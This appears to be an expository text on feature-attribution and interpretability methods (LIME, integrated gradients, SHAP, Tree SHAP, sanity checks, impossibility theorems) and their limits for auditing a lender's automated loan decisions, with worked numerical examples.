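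In *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (2021), Khakzar and colleagues raised this objection to methods that search for a pathway by pruning. They instead select units by their estimated contribution to the output in the original run, which would give A and C in the example. To test the selection, they scored each image's pixels using the pathways and checked whether removing the high-scoring pixels harmed the network's predictions. As in any erasure test, though, damage to the image may itself change the prediction. Even a correctly chosen pathway does not show that B could have taken over. An auditor needs to know this to say what change would have altered the output.

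### The microprocessor test

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording examined whether these methods fail only because researchers have not yet collected enough data. They simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip with about 3,500 transistors, while it ran the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They had the complete wiring and could record the state of every transistor at every moment. Because engineers already know how the chip works, Jonas and Kording could check the results of standard neuroscience methods against the right answer.

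In one experiment, they disabled each transistor in turn. Nearly half of the transistors made no difference and nearly half stopped all three games, but some stopped only one. A transistor that stopped only Donkey Kong carries out a basic operation which that game needs and the other two do not, so it would be a mistake to call it a "Donkey Kong transistor". In another experiment, they found transistors whose activity closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although those transistors do not process brightness in any meaningful sense. The methods found real regularities in the data, but they did not reveal the chip's organisation into parts such as registers, which hold numbers, and an arithmetic unit, which adds them.

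A neuroscientist could object that a method that fails on the 6502 might still work on a brain, because brains are noisy, contain many types of cell and were not designed by an engineer. Whole games are also a clumsy way to probe a processor. A researcher who could run short programs, such as one that adds two numbers, would probably have found the arithmetic unit sooner. People who know how digital circuits work can also read much of the chip's design from its wiring. The study is therefore better evidence against a few common methods of analysis than against the possibility of understanding a fully recorded system.

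Both objections are relevant to neural networks. An auditor with a copy of the model can run any input, change any activation and repeat the experiment exactly, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. But engineers had the ideas of a register and an arithmetic unit before they built the chip, and nobody has a comparable list of parts for a trained network. An auditor who finds a unit that is active for most refused applicants with new accounts is in the same position as the researcher with the "Donkey Kong transistor". To test a label such as "new account", the auditor could change the age of the account while keeping the other features fixed, look for other inputs that activate the unit, and alter its activation to see whether the decision changes as expected.

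## How do feature attributions turn a decision into scores?

An auditor who cannot label a network's units can still use a feature attribution to estimate how much each input feature contributed to the output. The attribution gives every feature a score, usually positive if the feature raised the output and negative if it lowered it. The list of scores is short and has the same form for a tree, a forest or a network. But raising or lowering the output is always relative to some comparison, and the record of a decision holds only one input and one output. Every attribution method therefore brings in other inputs from outside the record, and the scores depend on which inputs it uses.

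### LIME and the choice of a neighbourhood

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It imitates the model with a simple formula that only has to be right near one case:

1. Make altered copies of the case, for instance by deleting random words from a text.
2. Run the model on each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
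4. Find the weighted sum of a few features that best matches the model's outputs, with the nearest copies counting most. The weights in that sum are the scores.

In symbols, LIME looks for the sum g that minimises the following total over all copies z of the case x:

Σ exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here f is the model, D is a distance measure and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. The user has to choose D and σ.

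The choice of σ matters even for the lender's tree, which has so few possible inputs that an auditor could use all eight instead of a sample. Suppose refusal counts as 1 and acceptance as 0, and D² is the number of features that differ from the refused applicant's (0, 0, 1). With a very large σ, all eight inputs count equally, and x1 (missed payment), x2 (high debt) and x3 (new account) each score 0.25. With σ at about 0.67, each changed feature divides an input's weight by nine, and the scores become 0.09, 0.09 and 0.81. Only the smaller σ singles out the new account. The positive score for x1 reflects what a missed payment would add, although this applicant has none.

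LIME can quickly expose a bad model that a developer would trust on accuracy alone. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 per cent accuracy on posts outside its training set. For one post, the high-scoring words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class.

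Ribeiro and colleagues concede that there may be no weighted sum that fits if the model is highly nonlinear near the case, but the user can measure the fit on the copies. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines several sources of uncertainty in LIME's scores, including random sampling. An auditor who wants to reproduce a LIME explanation therefore needs the random seed as well as D and σ.

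### Gradients and integrated gradients

The gradient method needs no copies. It scores each feature by the slope of the output with respect to that feature, which is how fast the output changes as the feature changes slightly. In a ReLU network, the slopes are the weights in the local formula. In the two-unit network from the previous section, a positive output means "accept". Its local formula at (0.8, 0.6) is 2·x2 − 1, so x1 scores 0 and x2 scores 2.

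A slope can be zero for a feature that decided everything. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a network with one feature:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so a gradient-based score for x is 0 even though x is the only feature. A decision tree's output is flat everywhere except at its cut-offs, so gradients are no use for trees.

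Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the slopes along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

score of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average slope for feature i along the line

The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. Take the two-unit network with input (0.8, 0.6) and baseline (0, 0). For the first 5/7 of the line from the baseline to the input, only the unit for x1 − x2 is on, so the slopes are −1 for x1 and 1 for x2. After that, both units are on, and the slopes are 0 and 2.

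x1: 0.8 × (5/7 × (−1) + 2/7 × 0) ≈ −0.57

x2: 0.6 × (5/7 × 1 + 2/7 × 2) ≈ 0.77

The scores total 0.20, which is the network's output minus its baseline output of 0. If the baseline is (0.5, 0.5), both units stay on all the way from the baseline to the input, and the scores are 0 and 0.20. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose output is close to zero, such as a black image for a network that recognises objects. Both baselines here have an output of zero, so this advice does not settle which to use.

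A score is also not a recommendation to change an input. The network would refuse the same applicant if x1 fell to 0.4, even though the applicant might read x1's score of −0.57 as a sign that x1 is too high.

Another drawback of an all-zeros baseline, according to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), is that the meaning of zero can be arbitrary. If a lender's file codes men as 0 and women as 1, gender always gets a score of zero for a man because he matches the baseline. Swapping the codes gives women the zero score instead, without changing any decisions.

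Sundararajan and colleagues defended the straight-line path by listing properties that any attribution should have and arguing that only their method has them all. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, prove uniqueness from different sets of properties. None of these proofs determines which baseline an auditor should choose.

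### Shapley values for the refused applicant

SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, takes its formula from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the players and the model's output as the payoff. The method needs a value function v(S), which stands for the output when only the features in the set S are known. A feature's score is the average change in v when the feature joins the known ones, taken over every order in which the features could join. For M features:

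score of i = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S that leave out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. Lundberg and Lee prove that, once v is fixed, this is the only way of scoring features as a simple sum that has three properties: the scores add up to the output, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination.

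For the applicant (0, 0, 1), suppose first that the features are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The lender refuses seven of the eight possible inputs, so the expected output is 7/8 before any feature is known.

| Known features | Expected output v |
|---|---|
| none | 7/8 |
| x1 = 0, or x2 = 0 | 3/4 |
| x1 = 0 and x2 = 0 | 1/2 |
| any set that includes x3 = 1 | 1 |

Three features can join in six orders.

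- **x3** joins first in two of them and raises v by 1/8. In two more it joins second and raises v from 3/4 to 1, by 1/4. In the last two it joins third and raises v by 1/2. The average is 7/24.
- **x1** joins first in two orders and lowers v by 1/8. In one order it follows x2 alone and lowers v by 1/4. In the other three, x3 is already known and x1 changes nothing. The average is −1/12.
- **x2** plays the same part as x1 and also gets −1/12.

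The scores add up to 1/8, the gap between this refusal and the average output of 7/8.

An auditor could instead compare the applicant with one other person, by giving each unknown feature that person's value. If that person is (0, 0, 0), whom the lender accepts, only x3 differs, so x3 gets the whole difference of 1. If that person is (1, 0, 0), whom the lender refuses like the applicant, x1 and x3 both differ. When x1 changes first, the output drops from 1 to 0, and changing x3 then brings it back to 1. When x3 changes first, neither change has any effect. Averaging over the two orders gives −1/2 for x1 and 1/2 for x3.

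| Comparison | x1 | x2 | x3 | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all eight inputs, equally likely | −1/12 | −1/12 | 7/24 | Why is the output above the average? |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | Why did the lender refuse this applicant and accept someone with a clean record? |
| (1, 0, 0) | −1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | Why did this applicant fare no better than someone with a missed payment and an old account? |

All three lists are correct. The new account's score of 7/24 is small because the lender refuses almost everyone in the comparison group, and an applicant who saw only that score might think the account had played a minor part. The first list is the average of eight single-baseline lists, one for each possible input. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that this relationship holds for any model when the missing values are filled in without regard to the known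 ones.

Shapley values and integrated gradients can disagree even with the same baseline. For the function min(x1, x2), the input (1, 3) and the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients assign the whole output of 1 to x1, because x1 stays smaller than x2 as both increase along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values assign 1/2 to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

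Twenty features already have about a million subsets, so most users estimate the scores. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose method, uses the same kind of fitting as LIME but gives each set of known features this weight:

(M − 1) / [ C(M, |S|) × |S| × (M − |S|) ]

C(M, |S|) is the number of sets of size |S|. With these weights, the terms of the best-fitting sum are the Shapley values. LIME's usual weights lack this property, so its sum may not match the model's output even for the case it explains. With the very wide neighbourhood, LIME's sum is 0.75 for the refused applicant instead of 1.

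### Exact scores for trees

A decision path gives a crude attribution if each test is credited with the change in expected output that follows it. When all combinations of feature values are equally likely, the lender's expected output is 7/8 at the root, 3/4 after the test on x1, 1/2 after the test on x2 and 1 at the leaf, so the scores are −1/8, −1/4 and 1/2. If the tree tested x3 first, x3 would get 1/8 and the others 0. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017) notes that such path-based scores resemble using only the feature order set by the path, whereas SHAP averages over all orders.

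Tree SHAP computes that average exactly. To find v(S), it sends the applicant's case down the tree. At a test on a known feature, it follows the applicant's branch. At a test on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that took it. Repeating this for every subset would take too long, so the algorithm makes one pass and tracks the proportion of subsets that reaches each leaf. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) describes how it tracks these proportions.

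*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) describes a way to compute the scores in time that grows as T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L is the maximum number of leaves per tree, and D is the maximum number of tests per path. Calculating every subset of the M input features separately takes time that grows as T × L × M × 2ᴹ. For a model the size of Rotterdam's, the first product is about 21 million and the second has more than 100 digits.

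"Exact" here means exact for this v, which depends on how the tree is built. Suppose 40 per cent of past applicants had neither a missed payment nor a new account, 40 per cent had both, 10 per cent had only a missed payment, and 10 per cent had only a new account. A lender refuses anyone with either, using a tree that tests for the missed payment first. For an applicant with neither, Tree SHAP gives −0.45 to the missed payment and −0.15 to the new account. If the tree tests for the new account first instead, it makes the same decisions, but the two scores swap.

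The cause is a wrong average for cases where the account is known to be old and the missed payment is unknown. The first tree sends half of these cases down each branch, giving an average output of 0.5. But only one in five past applicants with old accounts had a missed payment, so the true average is 0.2. With the true average, both features score −0.3. Scott Lundberg told Sundararajan and Najmi by email that the algorithm assumes the data follow "the distribution generated by the tree" (*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, 2019).

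Another version of Tree SHAP takes the unknown values from a set of reference cases instead. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) lists the two versions separately. If an audit file records only "Tree SHAP", an auditor can't tell from that entry which version produced the scores.

### Filling in the absent features

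Researchers have argued for years about how to fill in the unknown features. One option is to draw them independently of the known ones, as in the calculation for (0, 0, 1), but this can produce impossible applicants, such as the 18-year-old with a long credit history. The other is to draw them conditionally, using only values that occur together with the known ones, which prevents such combinations.

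Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional filling but approximated it with independent filling, which is easier to calculate. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that SHAP should instead be defined with independent filling, because a score should show what happens when somebody changes an input to the model, and changing one input doesn't change the others.

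Their example translates easily to a loan. A lender refuses everyone with a new account and ignores whether the applicant is a recent immigrant. In its files, the two facts always occur together, and half of the applicants have both. For a recent immigrant with a new account, the scores are:

| Way of filling in | New account | Recent immigrant |
|---|---|---|
| independent | 1/2 | 0 |
| conditional | 1/4 | 1/4 |

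With conditional filling, knowing that the applicant is a recent immigrant is enough to predict the refusal, so that fact scores 1/4 although the model never reads it. This score would mislead an auditor who wants to know which inputs the model reads, as the 0 from independent filling would mislead one looking for proxies. Conditional filling also cannot distinguish a proxy from open discrimination. If the lender dropped the test on the account and refused recent immigrants directly, the conditional scores would still be 1/4 and 1/4, but the independent scores would swap, so an auditor who calculates both lists can tell the two policies apart.

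Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) conclude in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between the two kinds of score depends on the purpose. They trained a model on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and ranked each applicant's features by each kind of score. They then replaced up to ten features, in ranked order, with their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they used the independent ranking. That result was close to guaranteed because their model was a weighted sum, where a feature's independent score is exactly how much the sum falls when that feature is set to its average.

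Their second test favoured conditional filling. They took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes, and trained a model that tends to keep only one or a few genes from each related group. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 because they spread credit to related genes that the model had dropped. This suits a biologist who wants to find the genes behind a response, whether or not the model used them, but an auditor of a loan decision usually needs to know which inputs the model used.

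Kumar and colleagues find serious faults with both approaches. Independent filling runs the model on impossible cases that its training did not cover. A dishonest developer can exploit this by building a model that discriminates among real applicants but behaves fairly on the unrealistic combinations of features that Kernel SHAP generates, so that the scores look harmless.

Conditional filling makes the scores depend on which columns the auditor includes. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a missed payment or a new account, and each is independently true of half the applicants. For an applicant with both, each feature gets a score of 1/8. If the auditor adds a column for recent immigrants that always matches the one for new accounts, all three features get 1/12, so the missed payment loses a third of its score even though the model has not changed.

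Conditional filling also requires the auditor to know how the features occur together. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that this distribution is typically unknown and has to be approximated. One approximation is to average over past cases that match the known values, but this can give misleading scores when values rarely repeat. Sundararajan and Najmi tried it with data on 442 diabetes patients and a model that ignored seven of its ten features, and it gave nonzero scores to all seven. They also point out that adding a tiny amount of noise to the data would make every patient's values unique. Any one known feature would then identify the patient, and all ten features would get the same score.

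Some proposals are meant to keep the advantages of both. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) restricts independent filling to realistic cases, and *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) splits each score into a part due to the model and a part due to links between features. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists a third way of filling in beside the other two, which follows the causes behind the data and requires the auditor to know which features cause which.

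### Randomisation tests

Nobody has a list of correct scores for a large network, so researchers test attribution methods indirectly. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed two tests for saliency maps, which are image attributions that highlight the high-scoring pixels. In the first, the tester replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, all at once, layer by layer, or in one layer at a time, and compares the maps before and after. In the second, the tester trains another network on the same images with shuffled labels and compares its maps with the original network's. If a map hardly changes in either test, it cannot be showing what the network learned.

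*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) names guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM as popular methods that failed. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient method that discards negative signals as it works back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM builds on it. Their maps looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects, but a simple edge detector can do that without a trained network.

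The verdict on guided backpropagation may have been too harsh. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the weight test's result depends on the images. If a photograph contains a single object, a good map for the trained network and an uninformative map for the random one may both highlight it. The researchers therefore made images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps differed visibly from those of a random network. Both methods passed this modified test, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

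Developers still use the original test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to HiT, an image model designed to show which patches of an image it used. The maps before and after randomisation were less alike by rank correlation, which compares the order of the scores, than by Pearson correlation, which compares their sizes. How well a method does on the test therefore depends partly on the measure of similarity. Passing is also weak evidence that the scores are right, because a method can respond to every weight in a network and still score the wrong feature highest.

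### Disagreement between methods

Attribution methods often rank the same features differently. Sarpong and Commey (2026) report in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks, and that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same output was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. An organisation that can choose its method after seeing the scores could therefore pick whichever list looks best.

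Disagreement doesn't show that any of the methods has made an error, since the three lists for (0, 0, 1) disagree and are all correct. Sarpong and Commey trace much of the disagreement to five choices that users rarely see:

- the value function, which defines what it means for a feature to be absent
- the reference or baseline
- the path from the baseline to the input
- the distribution of altered copies
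- the rule by which some methods pass scores back through a network's layers

They propose a ten-item checklist so that studies report such assumptions along with the scores. An auditor could ask a lender for the same information, and whether the lender made these choices before or after seeing the results. Reporting a second version of the scores also helps. For example, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates both independent and conditional Shapley values for a model that predicts income from US survey data.

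### When irrelevant features score highest

Even exact Shapley values with a clearly stated value function can mislead an auditor who reads them as reasons. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compares the scores with sufficient reasons, calling a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient reason and irrelevant otherwise. For the applicant (0, 0, 1), the only minimal sufficient reason is {x3}, so x1 and x2 are irrelevant, yet each scores −1/12. The paper also shows that a relevant feature can score zero and an irrelevant one can score higher than a relevant one.

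A small example shows how the ranking goes wrong. A lender refuses people with new accounts unless they have a job, savings and a guarantor, and it accepts everyone else. An applicant with a new account and all three safeguards gets the loan. The only minimal sufficient reason is {job, savings, guarantor}, because anyone with all three gets a loan whatever the age of the account. With four independent, equally likely features and refusal as 1, the Shapley values are:

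- new account: 17/64
- job, savings and guarantor: −15/64 each

The new account has the largest absolute score, even though it is the only feature that made no difference once the other three were in place. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives an example of a decision tree whose scores have the same defect.

The signs of the SHAP scores give a true and useful description of the lender's rule. The new account has a positive score because it makes refusal more likely on average, and the three safeguards outweighed it. *Explainability is NOT a Game* rejects this as a defence of SHAP, on the ground that an irrelevant feature neither fixes the output nor plays any part in changing it. The critics are right for an auditor who asks which facts sufficed. Shapley values measure average effects, so a ranking by them could direct attention to the wrong fact.

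*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that misranking can occur in functions with any number of yes-or-no features. It doesn't establish which kinds of function are affected or how common they are, so it doesn't show how often a real lender's scores would mislead.

Marques-Silva and other colleagues have since proposed repairs that keep Shapley's formula but change the value function. In one version, v(S) is 1 if the features in S guarantee the output and 0 if they don't. The job, the savings and the guarantor then get 1/3 each and the new account gets 0, while the features of the refused applicant (0, 0, 1) get 0, 0 and 1. This rule always gives irrelevant features a score of zero and requires no baseline or data distribution. The scores take longer to compute, because each value of v now requires a sufficiency check, which is coNP-complete for forests and ReLU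 networks.

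## What can an auditor infer from an explanation of one decision?

A list of scores describes one applicant, but an auditor often wants to know about others, such as whether the lender would also refuse similar people of a different ethnicity. An auditor who can run the model can check this directly. If the lender keeps the model secret and hands over only its letters, each with an output and an explanation, many different models could have produced the same letter, even if every explanation is correct. Those models may produce opposite outputs for the next applicant.

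### Which models an explanation rules out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, turn this problem into a definition. The auditor starts with a class of models that the lender might be using, for example all decision trees with at most three tests per path. The letter then narrows the class in two steps:

- **F_predict** contains the models in the class that give this applicant the same output as the lender's model.
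- **F_explain** contains the models in F_predict that also give this applicant the same explanation.

An explanation is trivial if the two sets are identical. "The model refused you because its output was 'refuse'" is perfectly faithful but trivial. A reason the lender made up without looking at the model is also trivial, because it would fit every model in F_predict.

An explanation must do more than rule out a few models. A tree's slope is zero for almost every applicant, so a letter reporting a slope of zero rules out only the trees with a cut-off at exactly this applicant's values. Günther and colleagues therefore call an explanation informative only if F_explain is less complex than F_predict.

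They measure complexity by how well a class of models can fit random labels, which is known as Rademacher complexity. Draw n other applicants at random and flip a coin for each one, writing +1 for "accept" and −1 for "refuse". Find the model in the class that agrees best with the coins. The complexity is its average agreement over many repetitions:

average of [ max over f of (σ₁f(x₁) + … + σₙf(xₙ)) / n ]

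Here σᵢ is the coin's label for applicant i and f(xᵢ) is the model's output. Suppose there are two other applicants, Ann and Ben, and every model outputs +1 or −1. If the class contains a model for every combination of decisions about them, some model matches both coins however they land, so the complexity is 1. If every model left in the class refuses Ann but Ben's decision is still open, the agreement is 1 when Ann's coin shows "refuse" and 0 when it doesn't, so the complexity is 1/2. If only one model is left, matches and mismatches cancel out on average over the coin flips, so the complexity is 0. An auditor who receives an explanation that reduces the complexity has therefore learned something about applicants other than the one in the letter.

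### Why one slope reveals so little

Suppose the letter gives the slope of the output with respect to each feature, and the auditor knows only that the model is differentiable, meaning that its output has a slope everywhere. Günther and colleagues prove that the slopes are then uninformative. The proof changes a model only near the applicant in the letter, x₀:

1. Draw n other applicants and flip their coins.
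2. Take the model g in F_predict that fits the coins best. Its slope at x₀ will usually differ from the slope s in the letter.
3. Choose a region around x₀ so small that none of the n applicants is in it. This is always possible when features are continuous, because the chance that a random applicant has exactly the same values as x₀ is zero.
4. Bend g inside that region so that its slope at x₀ becomes s and its output at x₀ stays the same.

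With one feature, the bent model can be:

h(x) = g(x) + (s − g′(x₀)) × (x − x₀) × b(x)

The function b is 1 close to x₀ and falls smoothly to 0 at the edge of the region. The bent model belongs to F_explain and gives all n applicants the same outputs as before. F_explain can therefore fit any coin flips as well as F_predict can, and the two sets are equally complex.

If a model is exactly linear, one output and the slopes at that input determine the whole model. Knowing only that a model is nearly linear doesn't help, because its slope at one input can be far from the slope of the line. The function x + 0.001 × sin(10,000x), for example, never differs from x by more than 0.001, but its slope ranges from −9 to 11.

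### Scores, anchors and counterfactuals

For the lender's three yes-or-no features, SHAP scores are enough to reconstruct the whole rule. They average the model's output over many inputs, not just those close to the applicant. The refused applicant (0, 0, 1) had scores of −1/12, −1/12 and 7/24 when all eight inputs were equally likely. These add up to 1/8, so the average output is 7/8 and the lender accepts exactly one of the eight inputs. The accepted input has the same value as the applicant on features with negative scores and the other value on features with positive scores, so it must be (0, 0, 0).

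This deduction fails when the features are continuous and the model may be a tree of any depth. SHAP scores with independent filling depend only on the average output and the outputs for inputs that share at least one exact value with the applicant. A deep tree can give each of the other n applicants a tiny leaf that contains no such inputs, and use the rest of the space to produce the required scores. Additive models, which sum a separate function of each feature, have the same problem. SHAP gives the exact contribution of an income of £28,000 relative to the average, but if the function for income can have any number of steps, an auditor cannot tell from this what £29,000 would contribute.

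Günther and colleagues examine two other kinds of explanation. An anchor is a rule that the applicant meets, such as "account under 12 months and income under £30,000", together with the share of people meeting the rule who get the same output. A counterfactual explanation is an altered version of the applicant that gets a different output.

| Explanation | If the model may be very complex | Extra knowledge that makes it informative |
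|---|---|---|
| slopes | not informative | slopes are limited and change slowly |
| SHAP scores | not informative | the model is a tree of limited depth |
| anchor with exceptions | not informative | the model is a tree of limited depth |
| anchor without exceptions | informative | none |
| some altered case with a different output | not informative | the model is a tree of limited depth |
| the nearest altered case with a different output | informative | none |

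If 95 per cent of the people who meet an anchor's rule are refused, Ann could meet it and still be among the other 5 per cent. The auditor can be sure that she was refused only if everyone who meets the rule is refused. The nearest counterfactual gives a similar guarantee, because anyone closer to the applicant than that counterfactual must get the same output as the applicant. Most programs, however, only search for a nearby change that alters the output and don't prove that it is the nearest.

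A sufficient reason is an anchor without exceptions, so it passes this test for yes-or-no features. For a continuous feature it should state a range, because "Refused because income was exactly £28,417" may be a sufficient reason but covers almost nobody else.

### What restores the information

The table's extra knowledge limits how far a model can adapt to new applicants. A tree with at most three tests per path has at most eight leaves. One leaf must fit the applicant in the letter, which leaves seven for everyone else. If the letter also gives a counterfactual, a second leaf must fit that, leaving six.

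For slopes, a limit on their size is not enough, because a model could still bend sharply just beside the applicant. The slope must also change slowly. If it can change by at most β per unit of the feature, calculus gives:

|f(x) − f(x₀) − s(x − x₀)| ≤ β(x − x₀)² / 2

Suppose the output is 0.2, the slope is 0.1 and β is 0.02. The output must be between 0.29 and 0.31 one unit away, but could be anywhere from 0.2 to 2.2 ten units away. An auditor can therefore use the letter to draw conclusions only about similar applicants.

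The lender can also add information to the explanation without describing the whole model. It could certify that the slopes change no faster than a stated rate within a stated distance of the applicant. Günther and colleagues show that slopes with such a certificate are informative even if the model bends sharply elsewhere, as long as its slopes have some limit. Verification tools can produce comparable guarantees for small networks. The proof that the two-unit network accepts everyone in a certain range of scores is an anchor without exceptions.

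The definition is too lenient in one respect and too strict in another. An explanation counts as informative if it reduces the complexity at all, even trivially, and Günther and colleagues leave measuring the reduction to later work. The strictness is that one more decision by the model would usually count as uninformative too. An ordinary counterfactual is one more decision, and auditors do learn from large numbers of decisions. Günther and colleagues respond that, for these large classes, any number of uninformative explanations remains uninformative. That is correct for an auditor who assumes nothing about the model, but training algorithms don't pick arbitrary functions. A real lender's model may well treat similar applicants similarly, although the explanation alone doesn't guarantee it.

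### When scores are no better than guessing

An auditor may ask narrower questions than how the model treats everybody, such as whether a slightly older account would have raised this applicant's output, or whether a hospital's model responds to an X-ray watermark that has nothing to do with the disease. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP and integrated gradients cannot reliably answer such questions for moderately complex models.

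The proof uses two properties that these methods share. They are complete, so the scores add up to the output minus the baseline output. They are also linear in the sense that, if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Consider a model with one feature, the age of the account in years. The applicant's account is two years old and the baseline is zero. Completeness alone then fixes the score at f(2) − f(0). Three models built from straight lines show the problem:

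| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Output at 2.2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: rises steadily | 0 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| B: rises to 1.5 at one year, then falls | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| C: falls to 0.5 at one year, then rises | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0 |

A and B have the same score, but a slightly older account helps the applicant under A and harms them under B. A slightly older account has the same effect under A and C, but A's score is 1 and C's is 0.

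Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any score and any behaviour near the applicant, some model has both. Suppose an auditor uses the score to decide whether the output rises or falls with the feature. Let p be the lowest probability of a correct answer for any rising model, and q the same for any falling model. Then:

p + q ≤ 1

An auditor who ignores the score and tosses a coin gets 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, and one who always answers "rising" gets 1 + 0 = 1. The methods may do no better than this random guessing, because their total may not exceed 1 either.

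The theorem applies only when the feature can vary continuously around the applicant's value and the baseline includes values outside the range the auditor is asking about. The class of models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the applicant with straight-line pieces elsewhere, as ReLU networks of moderate size can. The lender's yes-or-no tree doesn't meet these conditions. Linear models don't either, and an auditor can correctly recover their weights from the scores.

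Although p and q describe the worst models, Bilodeau and colleagues give two kinds of evidence that the scores often fail on others too. In a class of very simple curves with one randomly drawn coefficient, the score had the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of the models. They also trained ten networks on each of five tables of data and three sets of images, then changed one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and measured how the output responded. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but no method did well on the images.

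Plain gradients have an advantage when an auditor wants to know how a small change to the input would affect the model's output. The gradient always gives the correct rate of change for a small enough change, whereas SHAP and integrated gradients also depend on the model's behavior at a baseline far from that input.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on altered inputs instead. For one feature, n random runs detect a real effect with probability:

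1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

Here ε is the smallest effect on the output that matters, δ is how far the feature moves, and L is the steepest slope the model can have. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs have about a 92 per cent chance of finding an effect, and the test never reports an effect where there is none. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, it takes roughly 20,000 runs to raise the chance above 90 per cent. A computer can do that quickly, but the lender must let the auditor run the model.

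### Checking explanations against other people's decisions

Applicants without access to the model could still pool their letters, perhaps through a charity, and look for contradictions. Suppose the lender's letter to the refused applicant says that it refuses everyone with a new account. If a fifth of all applicants have new accounts, about 20 of every 100 letters will be addressed to such applicants, and a single acceptance among those 20 would refute the lender's claim.

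In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) calculate how many letters such a check needs. They treat an explanation as a region around the applicant and a simple rule that should match the model inside it. The auditor sets an acceptable share of mismatches, receives the decisions and explanations for n random applicants, and estimates how many of the explanations exceed that share. The number of letters needed depends on λ, the smallest share of all applicants that any explanation's region covers, because an auditor can test a rule only on other people in its region. A sample of 10,000 letters will include about ten from a region that covers one applicant in a thousand, but almost certainly none from a region that covers one in a billion.

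The number of letters needed therefore grows roughly as 1/λ. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that for every method of auditing there are a model and a set of explanations on which the estimate misses its target at least a third of the time, if the number of letters is no more than:

1 / (2592 × λ^(1 − 8ε))

Here ε is the larger of the two margins of error that the auditor allows. To show how small λ can be, they construct a case in which the data lie on three concentric spheres. The model gives one output on the middle sphere and the other on the inner and outer ones. Around a point on the outer sphere, a straight-line rule either gets at least a sixth of its region wrong or covers a share of at most 3^(1 − d), where d is the number of features.

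With ε = 0.01 and this value of λ, 84,000 letters can be too few for a model with 20 features, and 2.1 billion can be too few for one with 30. These figures apply to the hardest models and assume data that lie on spheres, which loan data don't. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that anchors can be checked for tables with few features, because the anchors' regions are large. They expect checking to be far harder for images, because the region around one photograph contains almost no other real photographs. The analysis doesn't cover SHAP scores, because they come with neither a region nor a rule for applicants to check.

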